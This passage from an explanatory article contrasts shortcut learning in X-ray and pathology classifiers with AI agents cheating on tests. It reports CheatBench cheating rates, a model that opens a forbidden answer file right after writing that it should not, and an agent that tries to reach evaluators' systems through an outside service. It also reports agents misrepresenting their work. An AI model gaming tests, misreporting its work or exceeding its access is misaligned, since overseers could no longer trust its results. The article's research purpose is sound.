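More data therefore doesn't necessarily help. Data from a third laboratory with its own camera position and tasks adds another isolated cluster. To connect the clusters, one laboratory's tasks can be recorded from another's camera position. Xing and colleagues report that carefully chosen edits to existing recordings also reduce the shortcuts, which is useful when new recordings are impractical.

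### Agents that find the answer

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps and uses tools, for instance to open files or run programs. It can therefore act on its surroundings, including the test. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, divide cheating by agents into solution contamination, where the agent obtains information that gives away the solution, and grader gaming, where it exploits a flaw in the scoring. Both differ from solution hacking, which involves neither the answer key nor the grader.

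*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, measures how often agents do this when they get the chance. Each task makes clear that the agent should do the work itself, but contains a clue that leads to forbidden help. In one task, the agent must work out from visual details where a photograph was taken, and a leftover clue leads to a file with the coordinates. Trying to read the coordinates counts as cheating, but coming across the clue does not. The table gives cheating rates in per cent for five of the nine agents. The overall rate is the average across ten categories, four of which are shown.

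| Agent | Overall | Mathematical research | Professional documents | Board games | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39 | 82 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 92 | 100 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 90 | 55 | 25 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 78 | 98 | 55 | 100 | 15 |

Earlier press reports, such as Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026), gave a range of 48% to 82%. The paper's range is wider mainly because it includes Claude Opus 5.5, whose rate is far below the others. The rates also differ so much between categories that the overall figure is a poor guide to any one kind of work.

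An agent's cheating rate is roughly the probability that it finds the clue times the probability that it then follows it. An agent that finds the clue in every run and follows it in 20% has the same rate as one that finds it in 40% of runs and follows it in half of those. The second agent is more inclined to cheat, and its cheating rate will rise as it gets better at searching. Phan and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, found fewer clues than current agents and followed them less often.

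Details of the test also have a large effect. When Phan and colleagues ran Muse Spark 1.3 with a general-purpose harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) instead of its developer's own, its average rate rose from 42% to 97%. In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, rates were only 7.8% to 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute tested different models on different tasks, so the gap doesn't mean either result is wrong.

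Some of what CheatBench counts as cheating may occur because agents are unsure what is allowed, since most of its prompts only imply that cheating is prohibited. A chess task from earlier research asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms. When Phan and colleagues instead asked agents to demonstrate their chess ability against other players, cheating fell sharply. Adding "Don't cheat!" or telling agents to submit their own work could reduce cheating substantially but didn't reliably prevent it. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often when told to do its own work.

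Cheating also causes problems outside benchmarks. Mantas Mazeika, a co-author of *CheatBench*, describes in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* problems his team noticed on freelance jobs, where an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that one model, given a misconfigured task with no solution, ran code on an outside service to try to reach the AI Security Institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

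### Whether to call both shortcut learning

A network that recognises which hospital an X-ray came from follows a rule fixed during training, and it need not represent that rule as a shortcut or represent any alternative. An agent, by contrast, can notice a shortcut during a task and take it. In one CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for an assessment of its abilities. After seven failed checks, it found a file of a colleague's designs. It wrote that using them would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look at them, then opened the file in its next action. It could not have learned from correlations in its training data that the file held the answer.

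The case for one label is that both kinds of behaviour get a high score without the ability the score should measure, and training that rewards the score can produce both. The line between them is also unclear in practice. A model may have learned a general habit of looking for existing answers when its own attempts fail, and may follow it without deliberating. *Help Net Security* reports that models in the AI Security Institute's tests often didn't reason about cheating in their written steps and, when asked, described it as wrong less than half the time. *Why do models task game* also finds it unclear how much models' misrepresentation of their work reflects an intention to deceive and how much it reflects a heuristic that results in deception.

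Shortcuts in X-ray classifiers and cheating by agents support different conclusions about ability, which is a reason not to give them the same label. If researchers remove traces of the hospital from an X-ray, a network that depended on them has little else to base its prediction on. If they remove the answer file, the agent has to do the work, and it may be able to. A cheating rate therefore measures how often an agent cheats rather than whether it can do the task. The remedies also differ. An instruction can change an agent's behaviour within a task, but an X-ray classifier takes no instructions, so it needs different training data or a correction to its parameters.

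It seems better to use separate names and keep "shortcut learning" for rules fixed in training. A habit of searching for answers can be such a rule, and researchers can test for it by changing what the agent is allowed to do while leaving the files unchanged. If the habit ignores permission, the agent should behave the same way in both cases. The chess result and the effect of reminders suggest that many agents respond to permission, but too weakly to be reliable.

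### Which failures get reported

Case reports don't show how common shortcuts are. If a classifier scores well and then fails at a new hospital, the failure is publishable and researchers have a reason to look for the cue it relied on. Few people examine how a classifier works when it succeeds there. *Role of AI and digital pathology for colorectal immuno-oncology* describes two studies by Echle and colleagues in which a network predicted microsatellite instability (MSI) from slides with an AUC of 0.96, on outside groups of 771 and 805 patients. These results are strong evidence that the method works on new patients, but they don't show which features the network used or how well it would do among tumours of the same grade.

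A reported failure may not reflect a flaw in the model. Laboratories can determine MSI by different tests, which sometimes disagree. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, cites a study by Nowak and colleagues in which a model agreed less well with one of these tests, possibly because the tests measure different things. Performance can also drop at a new hospital because of a different scanner or staining method, which may blur the evidence the model is meant to use even if the model relies on no shortcut.

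CheatBench counts every run, so it can be used to calculate how often agents cheat, but its designers put an opportunity to cheat in nearly every task. Its rates are therefore weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where such opportunities may be rarer or harder to recognise. For medical models, the Warwick study is closer to an unselected sample because it tested leading methods across four cancers, not just a method that had already failed. Researchers would get a better estimate of how common shortcuts are if they ran the same subgroup tests on models that had passed tests at new hospitals.
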